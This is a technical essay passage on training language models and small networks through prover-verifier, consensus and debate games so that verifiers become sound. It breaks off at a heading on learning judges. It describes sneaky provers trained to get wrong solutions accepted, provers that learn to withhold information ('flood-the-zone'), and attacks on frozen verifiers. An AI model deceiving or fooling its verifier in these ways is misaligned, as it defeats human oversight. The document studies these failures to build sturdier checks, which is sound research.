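A pretrained model already uses "Honolulu" to mean Honolulu, so it starts much closer to one of the two Obama conventions than to the other, unlike players who start without a language. Partial pooling is also less of a risk if the model starts with different words for different states.

These meanings hold more firmly when the pull toward the reference policy is stronger. In the Consensus Game, Q lies between 0 and 1/2, so with λ = 0.1 the game can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 148. An answer the model initially considers 1,000 times less likely than another can't overtake it. With λ = 0.01 the maximum factor would be e⁵⁰, so almost any answer could overtake another.

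Leal's finding that only the reference matters doesn't extend to games of common interest. In the two-answer example, both conventions remain equilibria under a penalty of λ = 0.1, so players who started at the "Nairobi" convention would stay there even if the reference favored "Honolulu". The penalty guarantees a single equilibrium only if λ is above 1/4. When developers fine-tune a pretrained model, that model is usually both the starting policy and the reference, so both favor the same convention.

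They also favor the same answer when the model is wrong. The payoff in the Consensus Game depends on agreement, not truth, so if a model leans toward a common misconception, the game makes it more confident in that misconception.

Leal notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of fine-tuning language models, uses the same KL penalty, usually to keep training stable. He suggests that the penalty also selects among policies that get the same reward. If this holds for large models, a reference policy that argues honestly would favor honest play where honest and misleading arguments get the same reward. Where misleading arguments get more reward, the penalty only limits how far the model moves toward them. A pretrained model is also unlikely to be at an equilibrium of the game its developers train it to play, and in Leal's experiments a fixed reference that was not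 at an equilibrium left the players exploitable.

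## Small neural networks as provers and verifiers

Players in the Consensus Game took the meaning of their messages from a pretrained model. Networks that start without a shared language can also end up communicating honestly, even when one gains by misleading the other, as long as the other can check what it receives.

Cem Anil, Guodong Zhang, Yuhuai Wu and Roger Grosse studied this case in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. The prover sees a question x and sends a message z. The verifier sees both and gives each possible answer a probability. If y is the correct answer and y′ the answer that the prover defends, the two networks minimize

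- verifier: L_v = E[−log p_v(y | x, z)],
- prover: L_p = E[−log p_v(y′ | x, z)].

The prover always defends "yes". Its loss is 0.11 if the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if that probability is 0.1.

Suppose a verifier must decide whether a number n is composite, and it can divide but can't search for factors. It answers "yes" if the prover sends a factor of n other than 1 and n, and "no" otherwise. If n is 91, the prover can send 7. If n is 89, which is prime, no message will pass the check. This verifier is complete, meaning that some prover can always convince it when the right answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can get a "yes" from it when the right answer is no.

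### Who moves first

In training, a player's strategy is its network's weights. If both networks choose their weights at the same time, the relevant outcome is a Nash equilibrium. If one of them, the leader, commits first and the follower replies, it is a Stackelberg equilibrium. It also matters whether the players choose before or after they learn the question. Combining the two gives eight orders of play:

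| Order of play | Are honest proofs an equilibrium? | Does every equilibrium have honest proofs? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | yes | yes | nothing |
| Verifier, question, prover | yes | yes | nothing |
| Both players at once, then question | yes | no | the verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, verifier, question | no | no | the prover gives no information |
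| The four orders in which the verifier chooses after learning the question | no | no | the verifier becomes trivial |

A trivial verifier doesn't need a proof. If the question is known to be about 91, the verifier can always answer "yes", which is correct for 91 but useless for any other number.

A prover that moves first has an incentive to give no information. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of putting out so much material that nobody can tell what is true. The erasure game below shows where this incentive comes from.

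When both players move at once, they can end up babbling, with a prover that sends no proofs and a verifier that ignores it.

A verifier that moves first avoids this problem. If it commits to checking for factors, the prover's best reply is to send a factor whenever there is one. The verifier's loss is then zero, so it would never choose an incomplete or unsound rule. Likewise, a verifier that committed to reading in the earlier proof-and-reading game would get the better convention. The theorem's proof assumes that some deterministic rule available to the verifier is complete and sound. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* restates the theorem for language models. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) extends it to a game in which a separate translator rewrites a solver's answer for the verifier.

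Every verifier-first equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not verifier-first. Training the verifier as the leader takes a lot of computation, because its updates must account for how the prover will respond. Anil and colleagues therefore train for a Nash equilibrium with ordinary gradient steps and check afterwards whether the verifier is sound.

### The binary erasure game

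The binary erasure channel game, used to study where such training leads, is named after a model in information theory in which a transmitted bit either arrives intact or is erased. The game has two equally likely inputs, 0 and 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message and has to say which input the prover saw. The prover's goal is to make the verifier say 1 every time. The prover can send token 1 only when the input is 1, and token 0 only when the input is 0. All the other tokens are blanks, which it can send on either input.

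Let a be the probability that the prover sends token 1 when the input is 1, and b the probability that it sends token 0 when the input is 0. Otherwise it sends a blank. The verifier says "1" with probability q₁ after token 1, q₀ after token 0 and q₂ after a blank. Summed over the two inputs, the prover's loss is

L = −a log q₁ − b log q₀ − (2 − a − b) log q₂.

The verifier's best reply puts q₁ near 1 and q₀ near 0. Anil and colleagues add label smoothing, which keeps the verifier's probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1 and so keeps the losses finite. With smoothing of strength λ,

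q₂ = (1 − a + λ(2 − a − b)) / ((2 − a − b)(1 + 2λ)).

Suppose that λ = 0.05 and the prover sends blanks half the time for either input. Then q₁ is 0.95, q₀ is 0.05 and q₂ is 0.5. When the input is 1, the prover does better with token 1 than with a blank, so gradient descent raises a. When the input is 0, a blank does better than token 0, so b falls. Blanks now come mostly from input 0, so q₂ falls, which increases the advantage of token 1 over a blank when the input is 1.

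Anil and colleagues prove that simultaneous gradient descent ends at a = 1 from any start at which the prover sends every permitted token with positive probability. The verifier ends up answering "1" only after token 1. Token 0 and the blanks then all get the same answer, so b stops changing. Its final value depends on the start but affects nothing else.

The proof makes two assumptions that aren't covered by the theorem's phrase "reasonable learning rates". It assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, so that the verifier's answers always fit the prover's current behavior. It also treats all blanks as one token, although early in training different blanks can carry some information if the prover happens to send them at different rates for the two inputs.

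### Why the verifier does not stay deaf

Babbling is an equilibrium here too, in which the prover sends only blanks and the verifier outputs "1" half the time after any message. Learners still leave this equilibrium, because token 1 is reliable from the start. Even if the prover sends it for only one in a thousand of the inputs that are 1, the input is 1 every time the verifier receives it, so the verifier lowers its loss by raising q₁. Once q₁ exceeds q₂, the prover gains by sending token 1 more often.

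In a Lewis game, signals mean nothing when the sender chooses them at random, and the players need a chance imbalance to start a convention. In a prover-verifier game, the rules give signals their meaning. Learning must still start with every action having positive probability, because a verifier that never receives token 1 has nothing to learn from.

Without the rule, the prover can send every token for both inputs. Its loss then depends only on the probability that the verifier gives to "1" after the message, so in equilibrium it sends only the messages that get the highest probability. The verifier's probability after each message must match how often the input is 1 when that message is sent. Since all messages in use get the same probability, that probability must be the overall frequency of 1, 1/2. Babbling is therefore the only equilibrium outcome, as in cheap talk when the sender's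 bias is too large.

### A prover that anticipates the verifier

When the prover moves first, training has the opposite result. Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent from any interior start leads the prover to send a blank for every input.

The prover hides the input because its loss is logarithmic. A verifier that replies optimally says "1" half the time on average over the two inputs, whatever the prover does. For a given average probability q of a "1", the average of −log q is lowest when q is the same for both inputs. With λ = 0.05, honest signals give the prover a loss of 0.05 on input 1 and 3.09 on input 0, or 3.14 in total. Sending only blanks gives it a loss of 0.69 on each input, or 1.39 in total. If its loss were the probability of a "no", every policy would give the same total, and it would have no reason to hide anything. The simultaneous game doesn't depend on the logarithm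 in this way, since token 1 gets a better response than a blank under either loss.

The proof for the simultaneous game assumes a fast verifier, and in the erasure experiment the verifier took five gradient steps for every step of the prover. That looks like the prover-first game, because the verifier is always close to its best reply to the current prover. The difference lies in what the prover's gradient contains. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, set out the distinction. A leader follows the total derivative of its loss:

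dL/da = ∂L/∂a + (∂L/∂q₂)(dq₂/da).

The first term holds the verifier's answers fixed, and the second accounts for how the verifier's reply to blanks changes when the prover changes. In simultaneous training the prover follows only the first term, however fast the verifier learns. The table gives both terms at three points, with λ = 0.05. A negative number means sending token 1 more often lowers the prover's loss.

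| a | b | Probability of "1" after a blank | Verifier held fixed | Through the verifier's reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.65 | +0.91 | +0.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.32 | −1.10 | +2.00 | +0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.14 | −1.95 | +6.00 | +4.05 |

A prover in simultaneous training follows the fourth column and becomes more honest. A prover that leads follows the last column and becomes less honest, because each honest signal makes the verifier less likely to accept the blanks that the prover needs when the input is 0. Only the gradient for a changes sign between the two games, although Anil and colleagues describe the gradients as exact opposites. In both games the prover learns to stop sending token 0.

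Learning speed would matter more in a zero-sum game. At the verifier's best reply, a small change in its answers leaves its own loss unchanged. If the prover's loss were the negative of the verifier's, the prover's loss wouldn't change either. The second term would then be zero, and a slow prover facing a fast verifier would act like a leader. Fiez and colleagues cite convergence results of this kind for zero-sum games. The erasure game isn't zero-sum, because both players gain from a "1" when the input is 1.

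A training method that lets the prover anticipate how the verifier will learn would restore the missing term. One such method, Learning with Opponent Learning Awareness, updates each player with the aim of influencing its opponent's next updates. In the erasure game, this would push the prover toward giving no information.

### Messages that nobody can fake

Economists have studied such messages since the early 1980s under the name of verifiable disclosure. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025), a message is a set of states, and the sender may send it only if the set contains the true state. In the erasure game, token 1 is the set {1}, token 0 is {0} and a blank is {0, 1}, so the sender can hide the state but can't lie about it.

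In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if a sender can prove any true claim, then in equilibrium the receiver learns everything the sender knows. Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

1. If every seller stays silent, buyers pay 2. A seller of quality 3 does better by proving it.
2. Silence now means a quality of 1 or 2, so buyers pay 1.5 for it. A seller of quality 2 then does better by proving that.
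3. Only sellers of quality 1 are still silent, and buyers know it.

Economists call this unraveling. The falling probability after a blank in the table above is the same process, carried out by gradient steps.

Unraveling has known limits, and each one corresponds to a way a verifier could fail. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that unraveling breaks down when the receiver doesn't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has none. Suppose half of all claims are true, and the prover can find a proof for only 80% of the true ones. When the prover sends a blank, the claim is true one time in six. The verifier can't tell true claims that lack a proof from false ones, so it gives "yes" a probability of 1/6 for both.

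It also matters whether the verifier gives a probability or a verdict. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies receivers with finitely many actions and identifies conditions under which the sender does as well as if it could commit to a disclosure policy in advance. For example, suppose 60% of claims are true and the verifier must say yes or no. If the prover sends only blanks, the verifier does best to say yes every time. Every claim is accepted, so the prover has no reason to send a proof, and the verifier is wrong 40% of the time. But a prover with a true claim is indifferent between a proof and a blank, and may start sending proofs by accident. Once it proves more than a third of the true claims, most blanks come with false claims, so the verifier starts rejecting blanks and the prover has to prove the rest.

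A tiny reward for revealing the whole truth would provide that push. Sergiu Hart, Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry used this idea in 2017 to choose among the equilibria of disclosure games, and called the ones it selects truth-leaning. They showed that a truth-leaning equilibrium gives the receiver the same payoff as if it had committed to its response in advance. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) reaches the same outcome by ruling out equilibria from which a coalition could profitably deviate. These results suggest that when the sender can't fake its evidence, the verifier can often get the benefits of committing in advance without doing so. This isn't guaranteed when the number of verdicts is finite, because *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (2020) shows that a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist in that case.

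Sending a proof in the erasure game also adds nothing to the prover's loss. Suppose instead that sending token 1 adds c, that the prover never sends token 0 and that there is no label smoothing. When nobody sends proofs, the first one lowers the prover's loss by log 2, or 0.69, before c is added, since the verifier's probability that the claim is true rises from 1/2 to 1. If c is below 0.69, the prover learns to send proofs from any interior start. If c is 1, it does so only if it already proves more than 42% of the true claims, because only then does a blank lower the verifier's probability enough for the gain from a proof to exceed c. When c is above 0.69, the game therefore has two stable outcomes, like the earlier choice between a safe convention and a better one.

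### Training the networks

Anil and colleagues first trained networks on the erasure game with 16 tokens, 14 of them blanks. The prover had two hidden layers of 100 units, and the verifier had one. Both started with random weights and learned from batches of 2,000 inputs. The verifier first learned that token 0 means input 0. By about step 400 it accepted token 1 and rejected everything else.

High accuracy during training doesn't show that a verifier is sound. The prover's messages may happen to differ depending on the truth, in a way that a stronger prover would hide. Anil and colleagues therefore froze each trained verifier and trained the prover against it for another 500 steps in this game. They also ran a numerical optimizer directly on the messages to find the ones the verifier was most likely to accept.

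For comparison, they trained other verifiers with a cooperative prover, which was rewarded when the verifier gave the correct answer.

The second task was a visual search. Each image had 10 × 10 pixels in two colors and contained exactly one 3 × 3 plus sign, whose color determined the right answer. The verifier had four movable windows, each covering part of the image, and the prover's message of 32 numbers determined where they pointed. When the plus had the right color, the prover learned to send its position. When the plus had the wrong color, the prover sent the position of whichever patch looked most convincing, and the verifier rejected it. The prover can't change the pixels that the verifier finds at the position it sends.

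| Task | Prover during training | True claims accepted | False claims rejected after further prover training | False claims rejected when an optimizer wrote the messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure game | persuasive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Erasure game | cooperative | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Finding the plus | persuasive | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Finding the plus | cooperative | 100% | 0% | 0% |

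Anil and colleagues label the last two columns "precision", the share of accepted claims that are true, but they must have measured specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. Their captions use the term "specificity", and a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero.

The cooperative verifiers fail because their training is a Lewis game. The prover and verifier can agree that token 7 means 1 and token 3 means 0, and make no mistakes. But token 7 is a blank, so a deceptive prover can send it when the input is 0. The verifier would have to reject all 14 blanks to be sound, and cooperative training doesn't teach it to. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) describes the same problem in image classifiers that rely on a second network to select the relevant features. Without an adversary, the two networks can cooperate by exchanging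 features that are uninformative in themselves.

### What the stress tests can show

The attacks can prove that a verifier is unsound, as they do conclusively for the cooperative verifiers, but they can't prove that one is sound. Both methods follow gradients uphill from a starting point, so they can miss a message that the verifier would accept, if the messages near it all score equally badly. This hardly matters in the erasure game, because anyone can try all 15 tokens available for input 0. In a larger game there are too many messages to try, and Anil and colleagues acknowledge that there may be false proofs that are hard to find.

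The tests also don't measure how often training succeeds. In the erasure game, training continued until the frozen verifier passed. In the plus task, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and Anil and colleagues report the best checkpoint from the best of four runs. These results show that gradient training can find a sound verifier, but the theorem about every interior start remains untested even in the small game.

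Giving the verifier several training steps for each prover step kept the verifier from ignoring the prover's messages early in training. In the plus task, one verifier step per prover step was enough, but the prover first trained for 100 steps to answer the question itself, so that its first messages would be related to the correct answer. Training the prover to convergence beforehand made the results worse.

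### Larger games

The theorem on verifier-first play covers only verifiers that check a single message and never err, which limits it to questions whose answers have short, checkable proofs. Many stronger proof systems let the verifier ask random questions and accept a small chance of being fooled. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) argue in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that once such errors are allowed, the single-message game can have equilibria that are not valid proof systems, and valid proof systems that are not equilibria.

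Their four-input example correctly shows that a valid proof system may not be an equilibrium, because the prover can raise the chance that the verifier accepts one false claim from 3/8 to 5/8 by changing its message. Their argument that an equilibrium can be an invalid proof system doesn't work as printed, because the prover is supposed to send message 3 on input 3, although message 1 would get a "yes" with certainty. It is still reasonable to worry about invalid equilibria, since a verifier that minimizes its average loss can still be wrong on rare inputs, whereas a proof system has to work on all of them.

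Hammond and Adam-Day propose a multi-round game in which each player's loss depends on the worst input instead of the average one. They prove that the game's approximate verifier-first equilibria are exactly the valid proof systems. To reach these equilibria, they recommend that the prover learn faster than the verifier and that the verifier's updates account for the prover's reply. In the erasure experiment, the verifier learned faster than the prover.

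Hammond and Adam-Day compared the games on pairs of graphs with about ten nodes each, where the verifier had to decide whether the two graphs were the same apart from the labeling of their nodes. The verifier's network was too shallow to answer reliably alone. Over ten runs, a verifier that could question the prover learned to recognize matching graphs almost perfectly, while one that only received a single message did no better than it would alone. They attribute this to the task, in which a verifier that can ask questions can pick a random node in one graph and ask for its counterpart in the other.

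This experiment doesn't test the theorems about learning, because the networks were trained independently with PPO, without the leader's correction or the worst-case loss, as Hammond and Adam-Day point out. Their second experiment used language models.

Other work changed the players instead. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), the verifier, Arthur, receives selected features of an input from either a helpful prover, Merlin, or a hostile one, Morgana. Arthur doesn't know which prover sent them and may answer "don't know". *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies this setup to high-level concepts extracted from the input. Merlin and Arthur always share the goal of a correct answer, and Morgana creates the pressure on Arthur that the single persuasive prover creates in the erasure game when the input is 0.

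The separate helper can lead a sound verifier to the right answer for reasons that its designers wanted to exclude. In one dataset of personal records, the features "marital status" and "relationship" correlate with a person's sex, so Merlin can use them to tell Arthur the person's sex unless the designers remove those features.

None of these experiments varies who moves first or how fast the verifier learns while holding the rest of the game fixed. The two theorems about whether gradient descent leads to honest proofs or blanks are still proved only for a game with two inputs.

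## Language models as provers and verifiers

The small networks of the previous section started without a shared language, but a large language model can write a solution in English before training begins, and a smaller model can read it. Training has to teach the smaller model to tell right solutions from wrong ones written to fool it. Three experiments trained language models on such games. The verifiers generally improved, but it is doubtful that the players reached an equilibrium.

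### Helpful and sneaky provers

Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. The prover writes a step-by-step solution, and the verifier scores how likely its final answer is to be right. In the main run, the verifier was pretrained with a thousandth of the prover's compute. The same model plays both a helpful prover, which should give right answers that the verifier accepts, and a sneaky prover, which should give wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The prompt tells the model which role to play.

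Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier restarts from its initial weights and learns to rank right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the untrained prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
2. The verifier stays fixed while the prover, also back at its initial weights, trains by reinforcement learning. In the main run, this phase ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones.

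A small KL penalty pulls the prover toward its initial policy, which therefore acts as a reference policy.

The theorem that links the verifier-first equilibria of this game to sound verifiers assumes that an answer that fits the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't. The reward that worked best in practice breaks this rule. It depends on how a solution's score compares with the average of its batch, for example:

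| Verifier's score | Answer fits the role | Answer doesn't fit the role |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 above average | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.6 below average | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover thus loses less by giving a convincing wrong answer than by giving a right answer that scores below average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that follows the theorem, which gives the verifier's score if the answer fits the prover's role and −2 otherwise. Training went worse with this reward. The sneaky prover needed fewer steps to fool the verifier in round 3 than in round 1, and the number started to rise only from round 5.

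They suspect that under this reward the two provers quickly develop different styles. To check, they trained a very small model to guess which prover wrote a solution. With the better reward, its guesses were almost perfect at the end of the first round and close to chance in the last. With the theorem's reward, the provers stayed easy to tell apart throughout. A verifier can then do well on its training data by recognizing the sneaky prover's style without checking the mathematics. The cooperative verifiers in the erasure game failed in a similar way, by accepting blanks that had come to stand for "1".

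### Verifiers, human readers and accuracy

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues froze the verifier from each round and trained new provers that played only the sneaky role. They used three rewards, one of which depended only on the verifier's score. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4, although the attacks took longer in later rounds.

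Kirchner and colleagues found that training was unstable and the prover's text degenerated when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, possibly because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. The researchers can't rule out that other training settings would have worked at these sizes.

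The sneaky solutions became subtler. A round 1 solution to a problem about selling lemonade digressed into how many relatives lemonade sellers have. A round 3 solution to a problem about painting rooms was sensible except that it gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the characters bought four gallons of paint instead of three.

In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and the analysis used 15,983 judgments. A prover trained only to get the right answer became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. When provers were trained with the prover-verifier game, people's accuracy and speed improved over the rounds. By the end, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the initial model, which had learned from human-written mathematics,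 although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes, not attempts to deceive. The researchers showed people sneaky solutions only in an earlier pilot with ten contractors, whose accuracy fell from round to round. The sneaky prover may have learned to fool both the verifier and people, but the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may also have become tired or careless.

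Making solutions easier to check reduced accuracy. The helpful prover improved from round to round but ended at about 60% on the benchmark, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax.

### A fixed solver and a translator

Yegon Kim and Juho Lee tried to avoid this tax in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (February 2026) by separating solving the problem from explaining the solution. They first train a solver, based on Llama-2-7b-chat, only for right answers and then leave it fixed. It writes 16 solutions to each training problem, and two translators rewrite them:

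- The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong, and make the solution convincing.
- The sneaky translator also sees the correct answer and must argue for a different one.

The first verifier learns from the translations of untrained translators. Eight rounds follow:

1. Both translators restart as the base Llama model and train against the current verifier. Training stops when the sneaky translator's average score passes the faithful translator's on problems that the solver got right, or after eight passes through the data.
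2. The verifier restarts as the base version of Qwen2-1.5B, a smaller model, and trains on translations from all rounds so far, including the new ones.

The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems:

| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver after training | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The faithful translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, and translation lowered accuracy by the equivalent of one problem in 1,024. The tax almost disappears, but mainly because the design prevents the translator from changing the answer.

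The gap between the last two rows probably overstates the tax in the ordinary game. Kim and Lee point out that their ordinary prover had to write its proof without first reasoning through the problem. If it also restarted from the base model every round, as in the original scheme, it had to relearn the mathematics each time, starting from 9.6%, while a translator only has to relearn how to present a solution.

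It is also unclear whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test them on people, and their own example is not encouraging. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. In round 8, the faithful translator calculates 42 and 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and answers 126. The earlier faithful translation was wordier but showed the addition, which the verifier now has to do to tell the right answer from the wrong one.

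Their training reward also differs from the one in their theorem. In the theorem, the faithful translator always gains from a higher score. In training, if the solver's answer is wrong, a translation with an above-average score gets a penalty equal to its standardized score, and one with a below-average score gets a penalty of 2. Scores are standardized within groups of four, so the penalty for an above-average score is never more than about 1.7. The translator therefore does best by making a wrong answer only slightly more convincing than average.

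### What restarting does to path dependence

Urn learners in Lewis games get stuck because old successes outnumber new ones. Restarting the models from their initial weights every round removes one kind of memory. A prover that developed an odd style in round 2 doesn't carry it into round 3. Restarting also makes the rounds easier to compare, because the sneaky prover always starts from the same point. If it needs more steps to fool the verifier in round 4 than in round 2, the difference comes from the verifier's training, apart from chance.

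The verifier also trains on data from earlier rounds. If an early sneaky prover used one kind of mistake, later verifiers learn to reject it, and later provers have to find another. How long an early round influences the verifier depends on how the rounds are weighted. Kirchner and colleagues give all earlier rounds equal shares, so each round's influence fades slowly as more rounds are added. In the decoupled game, each round's share is twice that of the round before it. After round 8, the latest translations make up 256/511 of the data, or about half, and those of the untrained translators make up 1/511, or 0.2%. This weighting lets the verifier adapt quickly, but the verifier may stop recognizing an old trick, which a new sneaky translator can then rediscover.

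Restarting can also make the outcome depend more on the initial model. Every prover starts from that model and trains for a limited number of steps, so the verifier is exposed only to tricks that a prover can find from there in one round. Sneaky provers never build on earlier ones, unlike an attacker who keeps improving the same model.

Kirchner and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the starting point when they used a prover without the preliminary training on mathematics. The dynamics were qualitatively similar. None of the three experiments compared restarting with carrying the weights over, so we can still only infer how that choice affects the outcome from how the schemes work.

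### Letting the verifier ask questions

Hammond and Adam-Day also tested language models in their study of interactive proofs. GPT-4o was the prover, and GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs were correct. The other half contained a bug that GPT-4o-mini had inserted, typically by changing about seven characters.

They compared several protocols, some of which have different guarantees at equilibrium:

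| Protocol | What happens | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | The prover sends one argument | Verifier-first equilibria are valid proof systems only if the verifier never errs |
| Questioning | The verifier questions one prover | Approximate verifier-first equilibria are exactly the valid proof systems |
| Two provers | The verifier questions two provers who share a goal but can't talk to each other during the game | The same, if the provers can coordinate their strategies beforehand |
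| Zero-knowledge | The verifier should learn nothing except the answer | Every approximate equilibrium in which the verifier commits first and the prover second is a valid zero-knowledge proof system |

A second prover helps because the verifier can cross-examine the two and look for contradictions. Zero-knowledge protocols could prevent someone from copying a model by questioning it. They add a second verifier that tries to extract information from the prover, and a simulator that tries to produce the same conversation without the prover. If the simulator succeeds, the conversation revealed nothing beyond the answer. In an experiment with small networks on the graph task, a stronger penalty for leaking information generally reduced the leak. Hammond and Adam-Day take this as a sign that training converged to a less revealing equilibrium.

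On the code task, every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The protocols in which the verifier questions one or two provers gave the largest gains in accuracy, about 11%. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols had far fewer of these cases than the verifier trained alone, and the two-prover protocol had the fewest.

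But the training method distorted this comparison. In each of eight rounds, both models were fine-tuned from scratch, each on all the conversations so far in which it had earned a reward. For the verifier, these were the conversations that ended in a correct verdict. The lone verifier and the debate judge started out rejecting most programs, and training strengthened this tendency.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all programs are correct, and the verifier accepts 20% of programs whether or not they are correct. It then correctly accepts 10% of all programs and correctly rejects 40%. Training only on these successes gives the next round four buggy programs for every correct one. A verifier that learns this ratio will accept a program only if the evidence for it is stronger than four to one, so it will accept even fewer. In the two-state Lewis game, receivers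 ignored the signal when one state was much more likely than the other. Here the selection makes two equally likely states look unequal. Restarting the models doesn't help, because the skew is in the data.

To correct this, Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the verifier's verdict with the true label in some of the training conversations, starting with 80% of them and falling steadily to none. The lone verifier then became much more accurate, so part of the 11% gain had come from comparing the protocols with a baseline weakened by the training method. Average accuracy rose slightly for some protocols and fell slightly for others. Every protocol, especially debate, had fewer cases that the verifier always got wrong.

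### How close the players came to an equilibrium

At an equilibrium of the kind these schemes aim for, a new sneaky prover would not get a wrong solution accepted. The experiments provide different amounts of evidence on this:

| | Rounds | Independent runs | New provers trained against a frozen verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and sneaky provers | at least 5 | number not stated | yes, with three rewards |
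| Solver and translators | 8 | number not stated | none reported |
| Code checking | 8 | 10 | none in the main tests |

When a round ends because the sneaky prover has caught up with the helpful one, the verifier is not at an equilibrium, since the sneaky prover has just found a way to fool it. This happened repeatedly in the main run of Kirchner and colleagues. The sneaky prover needed a growing number of steps to catch up, which shows progress. But the increase is weaker evidence than it would be if they had fixed the mixture of old and new solutions in advance, because they chose it partly by whether robustness increased at this verifier size.

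The verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute provide better evidence, because they used the same mixture without further tuning and resisted every attack after the first round. But the attackers had only 8,000 steps and started from the same initial model, with the same regularization toward it. A longer attack, or one from a different model, might still succeed.

Kim and Lee show the training curves for only the first two rounds of the decoupled game. The sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round, which suggests that the verifier had improved. In their version of the ordinary game, the sneaky prover failed to catch up in round 4 and they stopped there. This could mean that the verifier had become sound. But the sneaky prover may also have failed to learn, since training was so slow that they had already given it the correct answers to speed it up.

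Hammond and Adam-Day's ten runs show how much the results vary by chance. They don't establish soundness, because the main tests use the provers that were trained with the verifier.

The results fit the small-network theory in some respects. The prover in the erasure game learned to hide the input only if it anticipated the verifier's next reply. None of the language-model provers anticipated the verifier's reply in its training updates, and none is reported to have learned to give no information. The comparison is loose, because Kirchner and colleagues reward the helpful prover for right answers and the faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer, so neither has much to gain by hiding the answer.

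The closest counterpart to the erasure game is a variant in which Kirchner and colleagues trained a single prover only to raise the verifier's score, whether or not its answers were correct. In early rounds, the prover ended up giving mostly wrong answers that the verifier accepted. As the verifier was retrained on these answers, the prover generally took longer to reach that point, and some verifiers eventually resisted it for all 8,000 steps. The theory would predict this if the verifier can learn to check the solutions. Among verifiers with up to a hundredth of the prover's compute, larger ones learned to resist in fewer rounds. But they did not always become more robust to provers trained with the other two rewards, and in the pilot study people's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds.

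In the game with helpful and sneaky provers, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, which the small-network theory doesn't predict. The theory also doesn't predict which conventions language models settle on when several would satisfy the verifier, such as spelling out every step or leaving the last one to the reader. Finding out would require running the same game several times from different initial models and comparing the solutions, which none of these experiments did systematically.

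## Debaters trained against each other

The helpful and sneaky provers in OpenAI's experiment wrote their solutions separately, so neither could point out the other's mistakes, as debaters can. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models through debate in 2018. Their idea was that a judge who can't find a small flaw alone can often tell who is right about it once a debater points it out. What the debaters learn depends on the judge, and on whether the judge learns too.

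### A judge that stays fixed

Most experiments train debaters against a fixed judge. This makes debate a two-player zero-sum game, so all its equilibria have the same value. If the debaters defend assigned answers, the judge's accuracy is the win rate of the debater with the right answer, so it is also the same at every equilibrium.

In another common format, one debater (Alice) solves a problem and the other (Bob) criticizes her solution. Whether honest play is an equilibrium then depends on the judge. Suppose the judge accepts Alice's solution with these invented probabilities, and Bob wins whenever the judge rejects it:

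| | Bob checks the mathematics | Bob quibbles about wording |
|---|---|---|
| Alice solves the problem | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Alice bluffs | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The only equilibrium is mixed. Alice solves the problem five times out of eight and bluffs otherwise, Bob checks the mathematics one time in four, and the judge accepts 67.5% of solutions. Longer training won't make Alice more honest against this judge. Learners that take simultaneous gradient steps cycle around this mixture instead of settling at it, because each keeps reacting to the other's last change.

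Suppose the judge is harder to distract and accepts a proper solution with probability 0.85 when Bob quibbles. Solving the problem then gives Alice a higher payoff than bluffing, whatever Bob does, so she learns to solve it every time. Bob keeps quibbling because it is still his best reply.

### A judge that learns too

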